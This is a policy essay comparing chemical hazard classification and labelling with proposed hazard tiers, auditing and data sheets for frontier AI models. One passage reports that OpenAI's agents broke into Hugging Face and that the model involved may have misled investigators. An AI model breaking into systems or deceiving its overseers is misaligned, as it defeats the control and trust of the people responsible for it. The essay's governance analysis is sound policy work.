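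The last remedy is to use several kinds of evidence, as the GHS does for many health hazards. A cheap question set could come first, to identify models clearly too weak to be dangerous. Agent tasks and red-teaming would follow for the rest, and controlled trials for models near an important boundary. A panel of experts would then judge all the results together. This protects against the weaknesses of any one test, but two panels can disagree about the same evidence. The rules should therefore specify in advance which results are enough to decide a tier. For example, a working attack that testers can reproduce should outweigh any number of low scores on a question set.

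## Deciding who assigns the tier and who checks it

Somebody has to assign a model to a tier and take responsibility if the tier is wrong. For most chemicals, the company that makes, imports or ships the product does both. Officials classify explosives for transport, and the European Union sets the classification of some other substances by law.

### Three chemical arrangements

Under the GHS, suppliers normally classify their own products. They collect the data, apply the criteria and print the label without needing prior official approval. There is a good case for this self-classification, because a manufacturer knows its product's exact ingredients, which may be trade secrets, and companies bring out new paints and cleaning fluids faster than any ministry could review them. The authorities can still inspect a product once it is on sale.

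Under the UN Model Regulations, a manufacturer cannot ship a new explosive until the competent authority has approved its classification. In the United States, a laboratory that the Department of Transportation has accepted examines the product and recommends a class, and the department makes the decision. The extra work is worthwhile because the first mistake could kill people, and there are few enough new explosives for officials to keep up. Fireworks are harder to manage because there are so many kinds, so the UN rules let authorities classify them from a table of types and sizes instead of testing every product.

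The EU officially classifies only selected substances, chiefly those that may cause cancer, genetic mutations, reproductive harm or respiratory allergies, and the active ingredients of pesticides. Proposals go through the European Chemicals Agency's Risk Assessment Committee (ECHA, 2025), and the European Commission then writes the resulting classification into law. Every supplier must use that classification. If a substance has no official classification, suppliers must classify it themselves from the available data, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assessment of impact*.

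This uses expert committees where the criteria need the most judgement, and it gives one answer for the whole market. But it is slow. The titanium dioxide case took nine years and ended without a classification, whereas an AI model might be obsolete within a year.

### How self-classification fails

Suppliers in the EU have to report their classifications to a central inventory, which shows how often they disagree. By March 2013 the agency had received 5.8 million notifications for 122,000 substances, an average of about 48 per substance. *Classification and Labelling Inventory* (Atlason, 2013), a presentation by one of the agency's scientific officers, reports that suppliers had submitted differing classifications for about 25% of the substances.

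The rate of disagreement between suppliers is not an error rate, because two suppliers can both be right if their versions of a substance contain different impurities or come in different physical forms. But Atlason also found that suppliers had different data, disagreed about the data they shared, or made mistakes such as leaving out part of the label. Agreement is also weak evidence that a classification is correct, since a company can copy another's entry.

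EU law requires suppliers of the same substance to make every effort to agree. In 2013 the agency opened an online room for each substance where suppliers could discuss it anonymously, and expected the entries to converge over time. They do not seem to have converged. The inventory now has numerous different classifications for most substances, according to DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a guidance page from the German accident insurers' association, and the agency does not verify the entries. In a 2022 proposal to revise the law, which EU Monitor reproduces, the Commission warned that wrong, outdated or conflicting classifications could increase people's exposure to chemicals.

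The European conflicts are visible because dozens of companies classify the same substance. An AI inventory would probably show far fewer conflicts, because a closed model has only one developer. If that developer assigned the wrong tier, there would be no second entry to compare it with.

In shipping, classifying cargo honestly can cost money. Carriers charge extra for dangerous goods, restrict where they can go on the ship and sometimes refuse them. A shipper who leaves the hazard off the papers avoids all of this. The National Cargo Bureau, an American inspection organisation, inspected 500 containers and reported in 2020 that it had found misdeclared cargo in 8% of the imported containers of dangerous goods and 5% of the exported ones. More than half of the 500 containers had some fault, but many of the faults were badly secured loads or missing placards, which are not classification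 errors.

The Cargo Incident Notification System, a safety network set up by shipping lines, has attributed about a quarter of serious incidents on container ships to misdeclared cargo. In August 2021 a container of discarded lithium batteries caught fire on the road to the Port of Virginia, before it reached the ship. The US Coast Guard found that the shipping papers listed the load as computer parts.

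Fires can also start in cargo that was declared correctly. Five people died after a fire on the *Maersk Honam* in 2018. Singapore's investigators could not prove the cause, but they thought it most likely that a disinfectant in one of the holds had decomposed. The rules put that chemical in Class 9, the miscellaneous class, rather than with the oxidisers, so an inspector who checked the papers would have found nothing wrong.

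The incentive to misdeclare is easy to put in figures. Cheating pays, in money terms, when

*S* > *p* × *F*

where *S* is what the shipper saves, *p* the chance of getting caught and *F* the penalty. Hapag-Lloyd, a German shipping line, announced a penalty of $15,000 per container in 2019. Suppose an honest declaration would cost an extra $500 and inspectors catch 1 false declaration in 100. The expected penalty is only $150. To make cheating a bad bet, the line would have to raise the penalty above $50,000 or catch more than 1 in 30. The shipper also has little reason to count the cost of a fire, since most of it falls on the crew, the carrier and the owners of the other cargo.

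### Who decides for AI today

AI developers mostly classify their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks outside assessors can "complement and support" this process, for instance by confirming that a company's tests measure the right abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select.

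*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by the French organisation SaferAI in December 2025, gave low scores to the policies behind these decisions. It scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the assessors gave a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

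| Part of the policy | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Treating them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, so the companies could do much better without inventing new practices. The gap is widest for governance, which includes who can overrule a convenient safety decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

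These scores measure what companies have put in writing, and a careful company can have a vague policy. SaferAI's benchmark is also partly its own, since the lead author of the underlying framework helped write the assessment. Several companies have revised their policies since then. But vague policies are a problem for a classification scheme even at a careful company, because an outsider cannot show that the company misapplied a threshold if nobody can tell what the threshold requires.

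### Proposals for outside checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. Under it, private auditors would verify developers' safety claims using confidential material, such as training records, model internals and interviews with staff. The audits would cover whole companies, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, and because a model that tests well can still be dangerous if its weights are easy to steal.

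Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade how far readers can trust an audit. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on one system. Current audits reach about this level at best, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second level, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. They recommend that the most advanced developers reach this level soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

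A hazard scheme could show one of these levels next to each tier. A low tier at the first level would mean that the company had shown assessors a weak model, while at the fourth level it would mean that assessors had good grounds to think the company was not hiding a stronger version. Governments would probably want fourth-level evidence for the models where it is hardest to get.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make some checks compulsory. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out three groups of developers:

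- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks.
- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also need a published safety policy and a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" for continuing assessment.

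A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license these organisations. They could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. If one of them found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. A developer that broke the verification rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. The smallest company in the top group, spending $10 billion on AI over the 36 months that the bill counts, spends about $9 million a day. Some companies might therefore choose to pay one such fine rather than accept a long delay to an important model.

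Under the bill, nobody would assign a hazard tier. Its groups depend on computing and money, and the verification organisation has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about that judgement of risk.

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and publish the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. They consider it a critical first step but want California to strengthen its network of evaluators. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, officials may catch only egregious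 violations. That seems likely, because SB 53 fines companies for breaking their own policies, and SaferAI found those policies vague.

California has since added SB 813, under which the state will certify verification organisations by January 2028. The framework is voluntary for developers, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's sponsor. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Massachusetts could go further by requiring independent testing of the most capable models. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the state's Senate has passed this requirement, but that the House version of the bill omits it and the session ends on 5 January 2027.

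Britain has the opposite problem, with experienced testers who lack legal powers. The minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. But AISI cannot legally require a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

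The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in its November report, with the lack of legal access second and the lack of independent verification third. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Such disagreement matters more for a classification scheme, because a tier that the developer can ignore would not constrain it. However, the committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Britain could make testing a condition of selling there, but it could not easily inspect a model that a company keeps in California.

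| Arrangement | Who checks | What they can see | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | A government institute | Whatever the developer agrees to share | No |
| California's SB 53 | State bodies | Published policies and reports to the state | Disclosure is, outside testing is not |
| California's SB 813 | Certified private organisations | Whatever the developer agrees to share | No |
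| FRONTIER Act, not yet law | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | For the largest developers, all relevant records at any time | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, with a panel of 60 experts | Documents on demand, and more in an investigation | Yes |

The last row draws on TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The EU's panel started work in June 2026. It can issue an alert about a model that poses a specific risk across the Union, which allows the Commission to investigate. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand a developer's documents. These powers resemble a national authority's power to start an official chemical classification, and they would be a sensible way to reopen a doubtful AI tier.

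### Who pays the assessor

Access is not much use if the assessor depends on the company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR investigated the incident. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, TNW reports. METR's investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to go through messages from about 1,200 agents. A version of the same model had taken part in the break-in, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. None of this shows that METR's findings were wrong, but it is a reason to seek a second opinion from an assessor that does not depend on OpenAI.

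Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to keep auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors" would be able to withdraw accreditation, as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the accountants of listed companies. They also call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that do not make them depend on the company they audit.

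There is good evidence from pollution auditing that who pays the auditor matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally hired and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent others to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers made all three changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from payment alone. A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model. Still, an AI scheme could copy all three changes, with a levy on developers to provide the fund.

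The FRONTIER Act would have each developer "retain" its verifier, so more of the old problem would remain. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry, but a company might have worked with the same verifier for some time before a report came out.

Government assessors can come under pressure too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. A government that wants its companies to win contracts abroad may prefer a low tier for their models and a high one for a rival's. An international scheme would therefore need protection from governments as well as developers.

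Expertise is also scarce, so the same people tend to move between organizations. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another the California emergency agency, and one of its advisers OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a young field, and all three people may be scrupulous. A waiting period strict enough to prevent these moves could leave a scheme short of people who know how to test a model.

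### Finding a wrong label

An inspector who suspects that a drum of solvent is misclassified can take a sample and send it to any competent laboratory. The inspector doesn't need the shipper's help, and the sample behaves the same way whether or not the shipper knows about the test.

An assessor who wants to test a hosted model depends on the developer for access. Anyone with an account can send the model questions, but its safeguards stay in place, so an assessor who gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards and little about the hazard. The developer can also see the questions and close the account. To test the model itself, the assessor needs a version that doesn't refuse, enough computing time and usually some knowledge of how the model works. The assessor also has to confirm that the tested version is the one customers will get. A check of the model file's digital fingerprint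 can confirm this, but only if the assessor can inspect the developer's servers.

Even full access does not guarantee a correct tier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that reliable evaluations are hard to build. A developer that has worked with a model for months may know of a dangerous ability that a visiting team would not find in two weeks. The law could require the developer to hand over its own test results, including unfavorable ones.

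Unreleased models are harder to check, since an inspector may not know they exist. A company can use a model internally for months to write code or do research, and the British committee also lists weak control of such use as a gap. Dangerous materials at a chemical plant are easier to notice because they arrive by lorry and take up space, while a new model is just another file in a data centre that was already running.

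Open-weight models are the most like a drum of chemicals, because any laboratory can obtain one and test it without asking permission. A false tier would therefore probably not last long. Several laboratories could also publish separate classifications, which would reveal conflicts as the European inventory does for chemicals. But by the time an error is found, other people will have their own copies of the model, and a regulator cannot recall those as it could recall unused drums with the wrong label.

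### Few developers, many shippers

However, AI has far fewer companies to supervise than shipping does. METR lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies. A government could test every new frontier model, while port inspectors face millions of containers and could not check them all.

The difference is large enough to make up for quite poor tests. If inspectors open 1 container in 100 and always recognise a false declaration, a cheating shipper has a 1% chance of getting caught. If assessors test every frontier model but miss the danger 40% of the time, a developer who understates the danger still has a 60% chance of getting caught. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage for AI, because the misses are not random and a developer who knows the assessors' methods can often guess what they will overlook. But regular testing by people with legal access would still be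 a much stronger check than a shipper normally faces.

Having so few developers also has a drawback, because assessors depend on each one. A port inspector doesn't depend on any one shipper, but an assessor with five equal-sized clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. AISI's trouble in September came from two companies, whose refusal would hardly have mattered if there had been thousands of developers. The reply also applies only to companies that train frontier models from scratch. Anyone who retrains an open-weight model becomes a new classifier, and there could be thousands of them, with no more reason to fear an inspection than the shipper of the lithium batteries.

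So no single arrangement used for chemicals would suit all AI models. The explosives rule best fits the upper tiers. The developer would propose a tier and submit its evidence, a licensed laboratory that the developer had not chosen would run the tests, and the competent authority would approve the result before release. OpenAI needed less than four weeks to confirm its rating of Astra, so a deadline of several weeks seems realistic. Until the authority decided, the model would be placed in the higher of the disputed tiers. Developers could still classify weaker models themselves, as long as the authority could reopen a classification when another laboratory produced contrary evidence.

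Developers should not decide which models are weak enough for that. Otherwise a company could avoid the official test by understating the hazard, as some shippers do to avoid a surcharge. The authority could require an official test for every model above a compute threshold, and for smaller models that do well on a short set of secret questions. For the largest models, the duty to notify the authority would have to begin when training starts, because a rule that applied only at release would not cover a model that the company kept for its own use.

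## Labelling a model so that its users understand the hazard

An approved tier helps only people who can find and understand it. Evidence on how well chemical labels and safety data sheets work is mixed, and an AI scheme would probably do better to copy the data sheet than the label.

### What is on a chemical label

A GHS label has six elements. A bottle of acetone, which burns easily and irritates the eyes, shows how they fit together.

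| Element | On a bottle of acetone | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pictograms | A flame and an exclamation mark, each in a red diamond | Fixed by the category |
| Signal word | "Danger" | Fixed by the category |
| Hazard statements | "Highly flammable liquid and vapour", "Causes serious eye irritation" and a warning about drowsiness | Fixed by the category |
| Precautionary statements | Advice such as keeping the bottle away from sparks | The supplier or the authority, with the UN's examples as a guide |
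| Product identifier | "Acetone" | Must match the data sheet |
| Supplier | Name, address and telephone number | The supplier |

The UN's *Classification and Labelling Summary Tables* give the pictogram, signal word and hazard statement for every category. Flammable liquids in Categories 1, 2 and 3 have the same flame pictogram. The signal word is "Danger" for Categories 1 and 2 and "Warning" for Categories 3 and 4. Only the hazard statement is different for each of the four categories, from "Extremely flammable liquid and vapour" down to "Combustible liquid". The category number is not a label element, so someone who looks only at the pictogram can learn the kind of hazard but not its severity.

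Some label elements replace others, which keeps the label short. Acetone's eye irritation alone would require the word "Warning", but its fire hazard requires "Danger", and a label never has both. Under the United Nations rules, suppliers may add their own text only if it doesn't contradict the standard information or cast doubt on it.

The rules also limit trade secrets. A supplier may withhold the names and concentrations of ingredients, but not the hazards. It must state that it has withheld something and disclose that information to the competent authority on request and to a doctor in an emergency.

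### Sixteen sections for different readers

Every safety data sheet has the same sixteen sections in the same order, so a firefighter can find the fire-fighting measures in section 5 whatever the product is.

| Sections | Contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Product and supplier, hazards, ingredients | Buyers and safety managers |
| 4–6 | First aid, fire-fighting, spills | Emergency crews and medical staff |
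| 7–8 | Handling and storage, exposure limits and protective equipment | Employers and workers |
| 9–12 | Physical properties, stability, toxicity, effects on the environment | Chemists, toxicologists and other specialists |
| 13–16 | Disposal, transport, regulation, anything else | Waste contractors, shippers and lawyers |

A supplier that has no data for a required item must say so instead of leaving it blank. This is a useful rule for AI, because a reader could easily mistake a missing test result for a good one.

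A data sheet usually describes the product but not the place where people will use it. So each employer has to turn the sheet into rules for its own workshop, just as a company building on an AI model would have to consider its own tools and customers.

### How many people understand the symbols

Of the 27,929 people across the EU surveyed in late 2016 for Eurobarometer's *Chemical safety*, 92% had seen the flame symbol before. Only 20% had seen the symbol for serious health hazards such as cancer, and only 14% had seen all four symbols in the survey.

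People often recognise a hazard symbol without understanding it. The exclamation mark was familiar to 63% of respondents, but only 17% knew that it could stand for a skin irritant, while 31% thought it meant a danger to the environment and 37% didn't know. This is not surprising, since an exclamation mark doesn't suggest any particular hazard.

Workers show a similar pattern. Sathar, Dalvie and Rother (2016), in *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall*, describe a study of 150 industrial workers in Malaysia in which 99.3% understood the flame symbol but only 27.3% understood the gas cylinder. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* reports a test of 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran on 11 signs. Only two signs, those for flammable substances and harm to the environment, met an American standard of 85% correct answers. A quarter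 of the cleaners understood the sign for skin irritants, a hazard cleaners often meet.

The workplace made a large difference in Tehran. All 18 cleaners at one hospital understood the explosion sign, compared with 5 of 15 at another. Training may be part of the reason, but the evidence on its effects is mixed. Sathar and colleagues describe two American experiments in which training improved understanding of hazard symbols. In the first, younger participants got 88% right afterwards and older ones 68%. In the second, a few years later, both groups still scored below 45% after training.

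Consumers also have trouble judging severity. A.I.S.E.'s *AISE Insites Research safety information on household products 2016* (2024) reports that people could not tell which products were more dangerous, even after reading the text that goes with each symbol. A.I.S.E. has an interest in the result, because it represents detergent makers and promotes its own safety icons, which it found were generally clear. But the finding is plausible, because the same symbol covers several categories.

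The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) describes a public consultation in which 39 of 53 respondents on the consumer side thought that chemical labels informed them properly about a product's dangers, at least to some extent. But 42 said the labels did not always, or did not at all, help them choose a less hazardous product. These respondents chose to answer a consultation about labels, so ordinary shoppers may well benefit less from the labels than they do.

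Simpler labels are popular but may not help much. *Study on simplified labels for detergents* (2024) compared three designs and found that most participants preferred the simplified one, but they remembered little from any of them. The design also made no meaningful difference to how hazardous they thought the product was or what they would do in an accident. Asking people which label they prefer is therefore a poor way to test whether it works.

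Users would probably understand AI pictograms less well than the gas cylinder pictogram. A flame looks like the harm it warns about, but there is no obvious picture of a model that can help with a cyberattack, and users would need training to recognise an abstract symbol. A short standard sentence with the tier next to it would be easier to understand.

### How many data sheets are wrong

Professional readers can make better use of hazard information, but only if it is accurate. In 2024, inspectors in 28 European countries checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets and found that 35% did not comply with the law, according to Textination's *Compliance of safety data sheets* (2024). The inspectors looked especially at information that had become compulsory in 2023, so some suppliers may have been slow to update their sheets rather than careless about the hazard.

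The inspectors' organisation described this as an improvement on earlier projects, but the raw figures don't clearly show one. SCHC's *ECHA Enforcement Forum Reports* lists 33% of 3,134 sheets as faulty in a project reported in 2019, and 17% of 7,049 sheets in 2010. However, inspectors in 2010 checked only the language and the sixteen headings, while in 2019 they checked what suppliers had written in six of the sections. In between, ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance* found faulty sheets at 52% of the companies inspected. The projects measured different things, so they don't show a trend, but the share of faulty sheets was high in every project.

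In one of these projects, ECHA also found that 17% of mixtures had a label that did not match the section of the data sheet that is supposed to reproduce it. An AI scheme could avoid most such errors by automatically generating the label from the longer document.

### What accompanies an AI model today

AI developers already publish a good deal about their models. In the 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document with headings such as intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. On Hugging Face, the card is the page people see before they download a model. Developers choose what to fill in. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards in 2024 and found that developers completed the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least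 often. A hazard would appear in the limitations or evaluation section.

System cards are the reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with a new model. They contain most of the public evidence on dangerous capabilities, including test results and the company's own rating. They can run to more than a hundred pages, and each company arranges them in its own way, so a reader comparing two models' biological capabilities has to find the relevant pages in both and work out whether the tests were similar.

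The EU's Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report describing the model, its risks, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets a summary at most. A separate form in the Code marks which facts about a model go to the AI Office, to national authorities or to companies that build on it, much like a data sheet written for several readers.

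Public grades are the closest thing AI models have to a hazard label. MLCommons, an industry group, launched the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It sends a chatbot thousands of secret prompts in twelve categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, and grades the answers on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". A chatbot earns the top grade if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its answers break the benchmark's rules. The other grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference system.

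AILuminate's grade is easy to read, but like xAI's standard for refusals, it doesn't measure what a model could do with its safeguards off. A model that could plan a cyberattack but always refuses to would get a good grade. The grade could still help a company choose a chatbot for the public, as long as nobody mistakes it for a capability tier.

| Document | What is standardised | What it leaves out | Main readers |
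|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Suggested headings | Often evaluation and limitations | People who download models |
| System card | Very little | A scale shared with other companies | Researchers, journalists and officials |
| EU Model Report | The topics it must cover | Common tiers; most of it is not public | The AI Office |
| AILuminate grade | Prompts, scoring and grades | What the model can do without safeguards | Companies choosing a chatbot |

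None of these documents gives a reader the same facts about every model in the same place. Nor are they checked by anything like the European inspections, so nobody knows what share of them are wrong.

### A specimen hazard sheet

A one-page sheet could fill part of this gap. The example below is for Heron 2, an open-weight model from an imaginary company. Tier 3 is the most severe. The GHS numbers its categories in the opposite order, so the sheet has to state that a higher number means a greater hazard.

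| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, released weights, with the file's digital fingerprint |
| Developer | Saltmarsh AI, with a postal address |
| Cyberattack | **Tier 2A.** Can carry out whole attacks on ordinary company networks with little human help |
| Biological weapons | **Tier 1B.** May be approaching the ability to help novices significantly |
| Chemical weapons | **Not tested** |
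| Loss of control | **Below Tier 1**, provisional criteria |
| Key | Tiers run from 1 to 3, with 3 the most severe. A: testers saw the ability. B: testers could not rule it out |
| Test conditions | Safeguards off, command line and saved web pages, closed network, ten attempts at each task, no further training |
| Safeguards assumed | None. Saltmarsh's own service refuses hacking requests and monitors accounts, but downloaded copies may do neither |
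| Changes that void the classification | Further training on hacking, biology or chemistry; connection to laboratory equipment |
| Who checked it | A licensed laboratory that Saltmarsh did not choose; approved by the competent authority |
| Restricted annex | Scores, margins of error and elicitation methods, for competent authorities |
| Incident contact | A telephone number, staffed day and night |
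| Dates | Issued 1 November 2026, review by 1 February 2027 |

The sentence after each tier works like a hazard statement. Every model in a tier would have the same sentence, so translators would translate it only once and companies could not soften it.

Suppose the first reader is a company that wants to build a tool for fixing software bugs. It quickly learns that the model can attack networks and that its copy may have no safeguards, so it should give the tool only the passwords it needs. But the company also plans to train the model on its own old bug reports, some of which describe security flaws, and it's unclear from the draft whether this counts as "further training on hacking". A better version would name the kinds of data that count, or let the company run a short official test after training and keep the tier if the score has barely changed.

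A cloud host may hold thousands of models for its customers, and its staff won't read a page about each, so it needs the same fields in a form that its software can process. The fingerprint would confirm that a file is Heron 2, but it no longer matches once a customer compresses the model to save memory. Under the chemical rules, when a worker pours a product into a smaller container for immediate use, the new container can have just the product's name and a reference to the original label and data sheet. A compressed model could likewise have a line naming its parent and linking to the parent's sheet.

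A regulator abroad would look first at who did the testing and under what conditions. The words "not tested" would tell it exactly which test to ask for. But it could not tell from the public page whether Heron 2 barely reached Tier 2 for cyberattacks or nearly reached Tier 3. For that it would need the annex, which another government might hesitate to share.

All three readers would also need the sheet to stay available. The European Commission's principles for digital detergent labels are a good example to follow. They call for information that users can reach without registering and in no more than two clicks, and that stays accessible for ten years after the last sale, even if the supplier goes bankrupt. The bankruptcy condition would matter for AI because young companies can fail while thousands of people still have copies of their models.

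An online sheet is also quick to change. Chemical suppliers have to reprint labels, and *Chemikalien-Omnibus* (Dobler, 2026) reports that the EU's governments agreed in November 2026 to give them 15 months to do so instead of six. Many AI models would be out of date before such a deadline. Saltmarsh could correct its sheet in an afternoon, although people who had saved the old version would still have to learn of the change.

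### People the label would not reach

A chemical label mostly protects the person who reads it. Someone who sees the flame symbol on a bottle of acetone has a reason to put out a cigarette for their own safety. When a model is used for cyberattacks or weapons, the user is usually not the one who gets hurt, and the victim, such as a hospital whose network goes down, has probably never seen the sheet. A warning that relies on self-preservation would therefore do little. The sheet has to go to people who can reduce the danger to others and have a reason to do so, such as hosts, regulators and companies that build on models.

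End users of a service also rarely choose the model behind it. A customer who asks a bank's chatbot about a mortgage could do nothing useful with the model's cyberattack tier. The only label element still worth showing would be the product identifier. If the service named its model and version, an investigator could trace an incident to the right sheet, and anyone curious could look it up.

A downloaded copy can lose its label because the sheet is a separate file from the weights, and anyone can upload the weights again under a new name without it. Developers could add a digital signature to make tampering easier to detect, although it would not stop anyone from deleting the sheet. Saltmarsh would compute the fingerprint of the weights, put it in the sheet and sign the sheet with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that Saltmarsh had issued the sheet, that nobody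 had changed the tier and that the weights were the ones the sheet described.

Hosting sites could cover part of that gap. A law could require them to show the sheet next to the download button and to hold back large models that arrive without one until somebody identifies them. Similarly, EU chemical law already requires an online advertisement for a hazardous mixture to mention the type of hazard shown on the label. ECHA's *Forum Pilot Project on CLP focusing on control of internet sales* describes a project in which inspectors from 15 countries checked for this. The duty has not worked well on its own. Indian Chemical News' *Majority of inspected products sold online breach EU chemicals laws* reports that the hazard information was missing in 75% of inspections in one round.

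A labelling rule should be easier to enforce for models than for detergent advertisements, because a few large sites host most model downloads and software can check every upload. People could still share files directly or use a site in a country without the rule. The rule would mainly catch careless people, but many of those who retrain and redistribute models have no wish to hide anything.

### Labels that attract misusers

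A label that identifies a model as good at hacking also helps criminals choose one. Warning labels on poison have the same drawback, but a poisoner still has to buy the bottle, while anyone can download an open-weight model for free. Skilled attackers would gain little from the label, since they can test models themselves and developers often publish the scores anyway, as Moonshot did with its 81%. The label would most help novices who couldn't otherwise tell a capable model from a weak one.

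Keeping a model's tier secret would be worse than publishing it, because hosts and companies building on the model would lose the information too. A reasonable compromise is to publish the tier and restrict the details. Exact scores belong in the restricted annex because they would let a criminal pick the strongest model within a tier. The description of how testers brought out the model's full ability belongs there too, because it would be close to a set of instructions for doing the same. This roughly reverses the chemical rule on trade secrets, since the details are withheld to protect the public rather than the supplier's competitive position.

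Europe already has something like a restricted annex for poisons. The label on a hazardous mixture has a 16-character code that a poison centre can use to identify the contents when somebody has swallowed the product. The composition doesn't have to be printed on the bottle. Freyr Solutions' *European Union publishes enforcement results showing significant poison notification deficiencies* reports that 15% of the mixtures in one round of inspections lacked the code. An AI authority could avoid similar omissions by refusing to approve a tier until it had received the annex.

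An annex would not help much for an open-weight model in the top tier, because attackers could tell from the tier alone which file to download. Only keeping the weights from becoming public would prevent this.

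## Deciding what each tier requires

A label can't secure a dangerous model or restrict who uses it, so a scheme also needs to set duties for each tier. The GHS covers only labels and data sheets at this stage and leaves such duties to national law, while the transport rules specify them in detail.

### From a packing group to a stronger drum

In transport, a substance's class and packing group directly determine the duties that apply to it, as three flammable liquids illustrate. The limits for air transport come from the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose rules build on the UN Model Regulations.

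| | Diethyl ether | Acetone | Turpentine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing group | I | II | III |
| Fall that a filled sample drum must survive | 1.8 m | 1.2 m | 0.8 m |
| Largest bottle under the lighter rules for small quantities | None | 1 litre | 5 litres |
| Most in one package on a passenger aircraft | 1 litre | 5 litres | 60 litres |
| Most in one package on a cargo aircraft | 30 litres | 60 litres | 220 litres |

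Other duties depend on the cargo nearby. Ships must keep flammable liquids apart from oxidisers, which would feed a fire. Some goods can travel only on certain vehicles. For example, lithium-ion batteries shipped on their own may fly only on cargo aircraft, normally at no more than 30% charge. A few goods may not travel at all, such as ammonium nitrate that could heat itself enough to start decomposing.

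How a developer releases an AI model is roughly equivalent to the choice of vehicle for hazardous goods, so a tier's rules could allow a hosted service with safeguards but not a public download.

### Beirut

In November 2013 the cargo ship *Rhosus* stopped in Beirut with 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, on its way from Georgia to an explosives maker in Mozambique. Inspectors found the ship unfit to sail, and its owner abandoned it. In 2014 the port moved the cargo into a warehouse, Hangar 12. Customs officials wrote to a judge several times asking to export or sell it. A 2021 Human Rights Watch investigation found that officials in several agencies had known of the danger and failed to act. On 4 August 2020 a fire in the hangar set off the ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed more than 200 people.

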